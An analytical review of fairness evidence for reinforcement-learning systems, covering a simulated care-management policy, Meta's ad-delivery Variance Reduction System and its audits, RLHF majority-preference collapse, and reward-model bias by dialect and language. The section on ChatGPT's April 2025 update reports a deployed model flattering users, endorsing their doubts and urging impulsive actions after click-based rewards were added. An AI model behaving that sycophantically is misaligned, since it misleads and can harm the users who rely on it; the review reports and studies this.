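No patient received care under the policy. The results for a test set of 318 people came from a simulator, a neural network trained to predict how patients' conditions change after each kind of help. Li, Li and Li (2026) explain in *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* that, in tests like this, researchers cannot use a simulator to independently certify a policy they optimised against it. Basu and colleagues trained their policy on records, not inside the simulator, but the policy and the simulator both learned from the same programme's data and can share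 its gaps.

Support for substance use made up 26% of the policy's recommendations but less than 0.1% of what care teams had done, so the network had almost no examples from which to learn the effect of that support. A second analysis, combining a model of outcomes with importance weighting, gave a similar reduction of 11 points. Basu and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that unrecorded differences between patients are unlikely to matter much, but both analyses adjust only for what the records contain.

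The fairness figures are weaker still. The full dataset included 33 Asian and 162 Hispanic people, so a random tenth would contain about 3 Asian and 16 Hispanic people. In a group of three, a single emergency visit changes the rate by 33 percentage points. The comparison by sex is also imprecise. In a sample of 318, an observed gap in event rates between men and women has a margin of error of about 12 points, yet the paper gives an interval of 0.3 to 2.7 points for the improvement. Following the same people under both policies would narrow the margin, but not that much if at least 12% of outcomes changed. The narrow interval probably reflects the network's smooth predictions rather than how much outcomes would vary among 318 real people.

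It is also unclear what the measure compares. The methods section defines it as the largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates, but the abstract describes it as a gap in acute event rates. The methods definition suits a yes-or-no prediction better than a choice among nine kinds of help. The paper treats a gap of 5% or less as acceptable, so the policy's 5.6% gap across racial and ethnic groups would fail.

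The published article lists all six authors as working at Waymark, a San Francisco company that provides care management to Medicaid patients. They therefore have a commercial interest in the result, although they released their code and acknowledge that a randomised trial would give stronger evidence. Waymark staff also wrote *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025), which proposes a way to withhold risky recommendations.

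If the true event rates were 58% and 46%, a trial would need about 270 people under each form of care to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To show the benefit separately in every racial and ethnic group, it would need about 540 people from each group.

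## What harm has been documented in deployed systems?

The best-known cases of algorithmic bias involved prediction systems, not systems trained by reinforcement learning. COMPAS is a risk score that some US courts consult on bail and sentencing. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The score used predicted costs as a stand-in for need. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients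 had to be sicker to get the same score.

Deployed systems can deny people opportunities, as when someone is refused a job, home or course of treatment, or never hears about it. They can also give some people worse service, making them pay more or wait longer for the same thing. In 2021 Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan analysed more than 100 million ride-hailing trips in Chicago and found higher fares per mile in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents. Exclusion compounds when early decisions shape the records used for later ones, as in the simulations of predictive policing. People can also rely on unwarranted confidence. For example, in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT so agreeable that it endorsed users' bad ideas.

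| Harm | Case | Reinforcement learning? | Was harm measured? | Was the cause established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost opportunity | Meta's housing and job ads | In the remedy; not shown for the original system | Unequal delivery was; lost homes and jobs were not | Largely: tests point to Meta's delivery system |
| Lost opportunity | US health-risk score | No | Yes | Yes: costs stood in for need |
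| Lost opportunity | COMPAS | No | Yes, as unequal errors | Partly: recorded reoffending rates differ |
| Worse service | Chicago ride-hailing fares | Unknown | Yes, as higher fares | No |
| Compounding exclusion | Predictive policing | No | Only in simulation | Only in simulation |
| Unwarranted confidence | ChatGPT's 2025 update | Yes | The behaviour was; its effects on users were not | Partly, by OpenAI's account |

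This section omits the sepsis policies because researchers have tested them mostly on past records. It covers Meta's advertising in the most detail because outsiders have tested both the original harm and the reinforcement-learning system that Meta built to reduce it.

### How Meta's ads reached unequal audiences

Each time a Facebook or Instagram user reaches a space for an ad, Meta holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

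total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the user is to take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose an employer bids $5 for a click, and the model predicts that a man will click with probability 2% and a woman with probability 1%. Leaving ad quality aside, the job ad is worth 10 cents in the man's auction and 5 cents in the woman's. If a rival ad is worth 7 cents in both, the man sees the job ad and the woman doesn't, even though the employer wanted to reach both.

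In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues developed a way to detect whether Meta's delivery algorithms skew who sees an ad. They ran pairs of ads with the same targeting and compared their audiences. Factors such as who was online affected both ads in a pair, so a difference between the audiences pointed to the algorithms. They found skews by gender and race that the advertiser had not requested. Later studies applied the method to job and education ads, and Imana and colleagues say the skews they found may break anti-discrimination law.

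Ad prices may also skew who sees an ad, apart from the predicted action rate. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found in 2019 that an ad for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, although women who saw it were at least as likely to click. Their explanation was that other advertisers bid more to reach young women, so a system that spends a budget cheaply shows the ad to more men. All these studies counted who saw an ad, not who went on to get a job or a home.

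### The lawsuit and the settlement

The US government sued Meta in June 2022 over housing ads on Facebook. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* traces the case to a complaint that a US housing official filed in August 2018. According to the department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government alleged discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. The lawsuit covered both the options Meta gave advertisers for choosing an audience and the algorithms that then decided who saw the ad. In *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc*, the U.S. Attorney's Office in Manhattan called it the department's first case on algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act.

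Meta and the Justice Department settled on the day the government sued, so no court ruled on the allegations. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed. Meta also gave up a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to build a system that would reduce disparities in who saw housing ads. The Justice Department said the settlement would end and the case would go to court if the government judged the new system inadequate. In January 2023 the parties agreed on numerical targets, and the Justice Department announced that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026.

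### How the Variance Reduction System measures a gap

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) compares an ad's actual audience with its eligible audience, which consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. It counts impressions, meaning the number of times an ad appears on a screen. For each group g, it calculates two shares:

E_g = group g's share of all ad impressions received by the eligible audience in the past 30 days

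D_g = group g's share of this ad's impressions

variance = ½ Σ |E_g − D_g|, summed over groups

"Variance" here means the smallest fraction of the ad's impressions that would have to move between groups for the ad's shares to match those of eligible impressions. It differs from the usual statistical variance. If men and women each account for half of eligible impressions and the ad's impressions split 40/60, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 10%.

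The baseline depends on how much people use Meta's platforms. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are eligible for an ad, and over the month each man saw 40 ads and each woman saw 60. The women's eligible share is then 60%, not 50%.

The measure can also miss the exclusion of a small group. If Black users account for 4% of the eligible impressions for an ad for a flat in a mostly white town, and none of them sees the ad, the variance is ½(0.04 + 0.04) = 4%, which is within both of the settlement's limits, 5% and 10%. The measure can completely miss exclusion by a combination of sex and race. If half of an ad's impressions go to white men and half to Black women, and each sex and each race has an eligible share of 50%, the variance is zero for both sex and race, though no Black man or white woman has seen the ad.

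Users report their own gender. Meta estimates their race from surname and postal area, using a standard method that combines census figures for the two. It then sorts people into Black, Hispanic, white and other. Asian and Native American users therefore share a category, so a gain for one group can offset a loss for the other in the combined figure.

### What the reinforcement learning does

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), who worked at Meta, describe the system in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. When a housing ad enters an auction, a learned policy receives a numerical summary of the user's activity and the sign of each group's current gap, which is negative if the ad has under-served the group and positive if it has over-served it. The policy then either raises the ad's bid or leaves it unchanged. In a second version,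 the policy either raises or lowers the bid.

To protect privacy, Meta updates the counts only after every batch of k impressions, so the learner gets one reward for the whole batch:

R = new impressions shown to under-served groups − new impressions shown to over-served groups

If women are under-served and a batch of ten impressions goes to six women and four men, the reward R is +2. A neural network assigns each impression a value, and training adjusts the network until the values add up to roughly R. The policy then raises the bid whenever the predicted value is above zero. Changing one bid doesn't affect which user comes next, so Timmaraju and colleagues compare the task to a bandit problem, although the feedback arrives late and covers the whole batch rather than each bid.

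Meta leaves race and gender out of the user summary, but the method works only if the summary contains something correlated with them. Suppose women are under-served and the summary implies a 70% chance that a user is a woman. Raising the bid has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so the policy raises it. For a user with a 30% chance of being a woman, the value is −0.4. If the summary contained no information about gender, the expected value would be the same for every user, and the policy could not steer the ad towards women.

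Meta trained the policy in a simulator that replayed logged auctions and chose actions at random, so the records covered every action. The engineers also added a copy of each batch with the signs of the gaps reversed, so each group appeared under-served as often as over-served. Separate policies for gender and race each vote on the bid, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

Timmaraju and colleagues then ran a two-week live experiment. The table gives the reduction in the share of housing ads with a variance above 10%, compared with ads delivered without the VRS.

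| Version | Gender, simulated | Gender, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

If 20% of ads had exceeded the limit for gender, the better version would have left about 5% above it. The simulator ranked the two versions correctly but overstated how well each would perform. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the gap between simulated and live results to the demands of running the system live and to auctions that the simulator did not fully reproduce. Developers of the treatment policies in the previous section rarely had live results to compare with their estimates.

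The policy cannot adjust for uncertainty in a measured gap. Meta adds random noise to the counts for privacy, and early in an ad's run this noise can reverse the sign of a small gap. The policy receives only the sign, so it responds the same way to a clear 20-point gap and to a one-point gap that may be noise.

### What the independent reviewer verified

The settlement sets targets for coverage, which here means the share of housing ads whose variance is within a limit. The consulting firm Guidehouse reviews Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed and pays Guidehouse, and the government approved the choice. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that Meta met every target for ads with more than 1,000 impressions from May to August 2024. Guidehouse had found the same for January to April.

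| Limit on variance | Target | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated each ad's variance from totals that Meta supplied and got exactly the same coverage. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but does not test the totals. The firm had no user-level data from the period, so it built an artificial dataset to test Meta's sampling, privacy noise and race estimates. Coverage in that dataset changed with the minimum probability required to assign someone to a racial group. Guidehouse accepted Meta's cut-off of 50% as standard practice.

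The reviews found two faults. In early 2024, a software problem made some samples of eligible users too small, and Meta's calculation left out some housing ads that advertisers had also labelled as job or credit ads. Guidehouse estimated that neither fault was large enough to change the verdict.

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) described an earlier review as a step towards fairness and announced that Meta would extend the VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require.

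### Meeting the target without reaching more people

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet these targets without giving anyone a better chance of seeing an ad. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced, because each sex accounts for 100 impressions. Meta could also reduce variance by "levelling down", which means showing an ad less often to the group that sees it most without showing it more to anyone else.

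The targets also count every ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. They allow 19% of ads to miss the 10% limit for race. Using about 33,000 political ads from 2024 as a stand-in for housing ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that if those 19% were the largest ads, they would account for 79% of all impressions.

There is no evidence that Meta has done this, and the Justice Department said in 2023 that the VRS would run on all housing ads. Guidehouse's figures are also weak evidence against it. From May to August 2024, 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the 10% limit for race, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300. However, an ad with 1,000 impressions is still small, and neither figure shows the results for the largest campaigns separately. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for small and large ads.

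*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer from the advocacy group Upturn, adds that the VRS covers only race and gender. The lawsuit also named religion, disability, family status and national origin. Two of the evaluation's researchers gave feedback on the explainer, so it is not an independent assessment of the evidence.

### Testing the system from outside

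Imana and colleagues also ran the first independent test of the VRS on real ads. They bought each ad twice, once with the housing label, which should switch on the VRS, and once without it. Meta may reject housing ads that lack the label, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so for the race tests the researchers selected only Black voters in some media markets and only white voters in others, then inferred race from where the ad appeared. They tested six ads separately for race and gender on three audiences each, for a total of 36 pairs.

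The VRS reduced variance by race. All 18 ads in the race tests had variance above 10% without it, but with it all 18 were below 10% and 15 were below 5%. Variance by gender needed less correction, since 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5% without the VRS.

One step in this calculation favours the VRS. Outsiders can't see an ad's eligible shares, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of the ads that ran with the VRS on. Those ads will tend to look close to a baseline calculated from their own average. But a separate check supports the estimate. When the researchers uploaded their lists, 43% of the people Meta matched to accounts were Black, close to the estimated 42%.

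Ads with the VRS on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. The drop in reach largely explains the rise in cost, because the budgets were fixed and reaching 9.8% fewer people for the same money raises the cost per person by about 11%.

Imana and colleagues broke down the loss of reach by group for the hair-product ad, which tended to reach Black women. In all three gender tests and one of the three race tests, both groups saw the ad less when the VRS was on, which is levelling down. The ad also reached fewer Black users with the VRS on. This is how the system should behave by its own measure, because the variance formula treats a skew towards a disadvantaged group the same as a skew away from it.

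I put more weight on the fall in variance than on the exact size of the loss in reach. The paired ads ran on different audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so they may have faced different competition. The ads were also small and set to maximise clicks, not reach, so a large housing campaign could lose a different amount of reach. And the test measures the effect of everything the housing label changes, and the VRS may be only one part of that.

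The job and credit labels partly address that last doubt, because Meta limits targeting similarly for all three kinds of ad. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label on three audiences. Black users received 43 to 44% of impressions under the housing label, 55 to 60% under the job and credit labels, and 60 to 65% with no label. The labels' shared restrictions therefore do not explain the drop under the housing label. The result rests on a single ad, but it also suggests that Meta's voluntary extension to job and credit ads was much weaker than the court-supervised version for housing ads.

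As a simple alternative to the VRS, Imana and colleagues divided the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each group. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, this reached more people in every group than one $20 campaign with the VRS. Most advertisers could not do this because they don't know their audience's race and Meta bars them from targeting housing ads by gender. Meta could split budgets itself using the estimates it already makes, but equal budgets would not guarantee equal impressions.

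### After June 2026

It is unclear whether the VRS kept running after court oversight was due to end. The Justice Department's case summary, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the last covering May to August 2024. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a page for developers updated in May 2026, still required advertisers to label housing, job and finance ads and limited their targeting. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' policies, logged only cosmetic changes to Meta's help page on these categories between 11 and 27 August. Neither page mentions the VRS. Targeting limits can't replace it, because the 2019 tests found skewed delivery even with neutral targeting.

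### Dispatch, outreach and the limits of outside testing

Some deployed reinforcement-learning systems have improved average results. Engineers at the ride-hailing company Lyft reported that a system introduced in 2021 to match drivers with passengers let drivers serve millions more riders a year. They tested it by switching between the old and new methods over several weeks.

Aditya Mate and colleagues (2022) tested a bandit system in a health-information programme for new and expectant mothers in India. Each week the system chose which mothers should get a call from a health worker to keep them listening to the programme's recorded messages. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 participants, the system reduced the number who disengaged by about 30% compared with the programme's usual approach.

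Both are field results, so they are stronger evidence of benefit than a simulation or an estimate from old records. But an average gain does not show whether every group benefited.

Outsiders can seldom do this work. Meta is unusually easy to test because anyone can buy two ads and compare their audiences. Even so, advertisers never see the adjusted bids, the reviewer receives no information on costs, and privacy noise could explain a discrepancy between an auditor's count and Meta's. A researcher outside a hospital or ride-hailing company usually can't assign people to a policy at random, so confounding is hard to rule out. For example, public trip records revealed the pattern in Chicago fares but not the algorithm that set them.

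Operators have the data and can run experiments, but publishing an unfavourable result exposes them to lawsuits and bad publicity. Published successes are therefore weak evidence about systems whose operators have published nothing. Imana and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to run test ads and examine the scores that decide each auction, with safeguards for users' privacy.

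## Whose preferences does a language model learn from human feedback?

A language model trained with RLHF mostly learns what the majority of its raters prefer. Depending on one training setting, it may give the majority's favourite answer almost every time, even when three in ten raters prefer another.

### From paired answers to a trained model

RLHF usually has three steps. Developers first train a language model to imitate well-written answers. They then show people a prompt with two of the model's answers and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is one action, so this is a bandit problem.

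Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

Pr(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Training finds the rewards that best explain the raters' choices. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the fitted gap r_A − r_B is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Only the gap affects the predicted choices, so rewards of 0.85 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 10.85 and 10.

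The last step then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from where they started, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the model from drifting towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The best policy under this objective gives each answer with probability proportional to

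π₀(answer) × e^(reward/β)

### How 70% becomes nearly 100%

If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A (7/3)^(1/β) times as often as B. At β = 0.1, this factor is about 4,800, so the model gives B about 0.02% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model gives B in this case and two others.

| Penalty weight β | Raters split 70/30 | Raters split 51/49 | Raters split 70/30, starting model gives B 10% of the time |
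|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost never | 1.8% | almost never |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 40% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 30% | 49% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 48% | 50% | 9.3% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. They show that it can happen even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. A heavier penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it pulls the model back towards the starting model's behavior, as the last column shows.

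Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over several answers. The best policy then gives each answer with probability proportional to e^reward, which here means a 70/30 split whatever the starting model. In tests, this reduced the distance between the language model's answers and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. Because the tests compared the language model only with the reward model, they don't show that people were happier with the answers.

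Matching the split in users' preferences can satisfy fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. Suppose 70% of users always want A, 30% always want B, and the model can't tell them apart. Always giving A satisfies 70% of users. Giving A at random 70% of the time and B the rest satisfies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, though the minority now gets its preferred answer 30% of the time instead of never. Asking users what they want would satisfy more of them than either approach. On factual questions, a model shouldn't give a false answer 30% of the time just because 30% of raters believed it.

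A 70/30 split could also come from raters who are all unsure and each pick A seven times in ten, so it doesn't prove that a minority exists.

### When the raters differ from the users

An unrepresentative pool of raters is a separate problem. Suppose users are evenly split between A and B, but 70% of the raters prefer A. The correct reward gap is zero, and a model trained on it would keep giving both answers equally often at any β. But the fitted gap is 0.85, so at β = 0.1 half the users almost never get the answer they want. Recruiting different raters or reweighting the existing ones would fix this, but it would not prevent collapse where users really are split 70/30.

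In *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues estimate that a typical pool has around a thousand annotators, mostly from Western, educated and rich countries. They argue that developers choose similar raters because they agree more with each other, which makes the data less noisy. These are rough descriptions of industry practice, not survey findings.

### One reward model for conflicting groups

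When groups of raters want different things, a single reward model fits the average of their preferences, weighted by how many comparisons each group supplied. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on how much worse off this leaves a group whose preferences are distinctive. The bound is proportional to one minus the group's share of the raters, so it rises by 80% as the share falls from 50% to 10%.

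An experiment using GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups showed a stronger effect on how often one reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority raters | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. Most of the damage occurs by the second row, where the minority is still a third of the raters.

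A shared reward model can also serve groups of equal size poorly. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of 20 raters who preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. They clustered the raters by the answers they had chosen and trained a separate reward model for each cluster. Accuracy rose from 46.9% with one shared model to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

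The experiment used only 971 comparisons on 20 prompts, its reward model was a logistic regression, and no language model was trained on the result. The shared model did worse than guessing, so some of the improvement may come from replacing a poor baseline. With a quarter of the raters held back for testing, each group's accuracy was measured on about 80 comparisons and has a standard error of 5 or 6 points. The two worst-served groups gained 28 and 33 points, which is well beyond chance, but the 6-point fall in the gap could be due to chance.

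### Training for the worst-served group

MaxMin-RLHF applies the max-min rule to language models:

choose π to maximise (lowest average reward of any group) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The developer doesn't need to know which group each rater belongs to, but has to choose the number of groups. The algorithm starts with one reward model per group, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, and refits each model to its raters. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Then, at every step of training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and moves the language model towards that group's preferences.

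In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced reviews that were positive but not short, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both.

The results for a larger model, Tulu2-7B, are harder to interpret. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with the original model's, judging by the minority's preferences. On one dataset, MaxMin-RLHF won 60% of the time, while ordinary RLHF trained on a 10-to-1 mix of raters won 45%. However, MaxMin-RLHF appears to have been trained on an even split of raters. With an even split, ordinary RLHF won 52% of the time, and on the other two datasets it trailed MaxMin-RLHF by only 2 or 3 points for the minority. Each win rate is based on 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points.

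The method also has to compare rewards between groups, but paired choices don't provide a common scale. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would leave its predicted choices unchanged but could stop that group from counting as the worst served. Developers therefore have to decide how to make the groups' rewards comparable, and that decision can determine which groups the training helps.

### Groups with few records

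In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF served them worse as their share fell below about 20%. This happens because each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, so the algorithm may correctly identify the worst-served group and still estimate its preferences poorly.

SharedRep-RLHF splits the reward model into a shared layer and a small set of weights for each group. The shared layer learns from everyone's comparisons to recognise traits such as brevity or correctness, and the weights represent how much each group values those traits. A minority group's few comparisons then only need to determine its weights. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, as in pessimistic offline learning.

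Mukherjee and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks with simulated preferences. In the film-review task, both groups liked brevity, and the minority also wanted a positive tone. In the maths task, both valued correct answers, but the majority wanted short ones and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score. A model trained on the true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths.

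| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was very small. On maths, MaxMin-RLHF did better than sharing once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because that group then had enough data of its own and the shared layer only restricted it. But MaxMin-RLHF scored lower on maths with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, so differences of a few hundredths may be luck.

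The theory's error bound for each group depends on the total number of comparisons rather than the number that group supplied. The bound can't be correct for a group that supplied none, because the data would contain no information about its weights.

### Preferences that should not be served

Some minority preferences are bad. A few raters will prefer answers that insult an ethnic group or recommend a fake cure. Max-min training is especially vulnerable to these preferences because it adjusts the model towards the worst-served group, and a group that wants such answers will be dissatisfied with any decent model.

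One reply is to set limits first and apply the max-min rule only to the answers that remain. Developers could exclude abusive and false answers, then balance the groups' wishes about length, tone or detail. Sahoo and colleagues would similarly restrict training to a core of perhaps 30 values based on human rights, though their reason is to keep the computation manageable. Somebody still has to draw up the list, and people will disagree about borderline political and religious questions.

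Another reply is that averaging suppresses rare preferences, whether or not they are harmful. A minority that wants brief answers is overruled just as surely as one that wants abusive answers, and a harmful preference held by most raters prevails. The objection is a good reason not to apply max-min to every preference, but it only weakly supports following the majority. The experiments above don't test this issue, since their simulated groups disagreed only about harmless matters such as length and tone.

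### Measured bias by dialect, language and group

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of answers, both in mainstream American English and in a rule-based translation into African American Language. The models were on average 4 points less accurate at predicting the preferred answer in the translated pairs, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model scored a refusal higher. When the question omitted "is" and the possessive "'s", the model scored an answer that gave a PIN higher.

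All 17 models also scored the mainstream versions higher. But the translations can sound unnatural, and on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, 11 of the 17 models gave the African American version the higher average score. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) also found no uniform penalty. Eight of ten reward models scored the same answer differently depending on the dialect of the question, but the effects were small and changed direction between tasks. The evidence is therefore stronger for the loss of accuracy than for a general penalty on the dialect.

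Another test keeps the answer fixed and changes who seems to be asking. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a recent reward model gives identical answers higher scores when the prompt signals a white or male person. This gap alone need not change what a language model learns, because training compares answers to the same prompt, and raising all their scores equally leaves the best policy unchanged. The paper also reports that the reward model favours answers tailored to the person the prompt suggests, which does affect training because it rewards the language model for treating people differently.

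Score shifts matter more when a company uses a single cut-off to accept or block answers. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave reward models the same professionally translated prompts and answers in 23 languages. Languages with less text on the web received higher scores. With the cut-off at the median, acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. One model accepted 23% of safety-test answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian, although it usually ranked the better answer first in both languages.

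Higher scores do not benefit Ukrainian speakers if they let more harmful answers through. Zhou and colleagues also found that scores tended to rise with the model's uncertainty about the text, whereas a pessimistic method would lower them. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models also rank answers less accurately and less consistently in some of these languages, such as Thai and Vietnamese, than in English or Chinese.

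*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinions of seven reward models with US survey answers from 60 demographic groups. The models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67, and matched Southerners and people with less formal education best. Instructions to favour a particular group did not remove the bias. The method turns raw rewards into percentages, so a model whose rewards are close together appears to hold evenly spread opinions. Some groups may therefore match well only because their answers are evenly spread.

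It is unclear whether better reward models are fairer. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences between groups in every model it tested, but smaller ones in the top performers. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that a high rank on a standard benchmark did not predict good results on social questions. The second-ranked model scored 94 on that benchmark but only about 65% on two tests of moral judgement. Developers would therefore have to test for group bias directly.

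### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

Feedback from real users can also skew a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, which was then a main ChatGPT model. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

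A small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0 on clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.6 on both. If clicks have half the weight of the main signal, the honest answer wins by 1.0 to 0.9. With equal weights, it loses by 1.0 to 1.2. At β = 0.1, a model that started with both answers equally likely would give the honest one 73% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its own.)

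The checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. That trial relied partly on the same clicks as the training, so it had the same weakness. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

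This is strong evidence of a fault in a deployed system, because OpenAI had reasons not to publicize it. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On either account, OpenAI had wanted to know whether an answer was good for people, but the clicks recorded whether they liked it at that moment. People who click may also differ from those who don't, but OpenAI did not report who clicked or whether some groups of users were affected more than others.

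OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

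## Why does reinforcement learning change how confident language models are?

Reinforcement learning tends to make language models more confident because the usual rewards are either higher for confident wording or unaffected by confidence. Adding a reward for accurate confidence largely corrects this on tasks like those used in training, and partly corrects it on other tasks.

### How to read a model's confidence

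A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Long answers get low probabilities even when the model is confident about the facts, because the probability is split among the many ways to word the same fact. Researchers therefore often use multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. They may also ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

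A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 answers match, the confidence would be 70%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated percentages are not, or the reverse. Stated confidence matters more to users because they normally see only the text.

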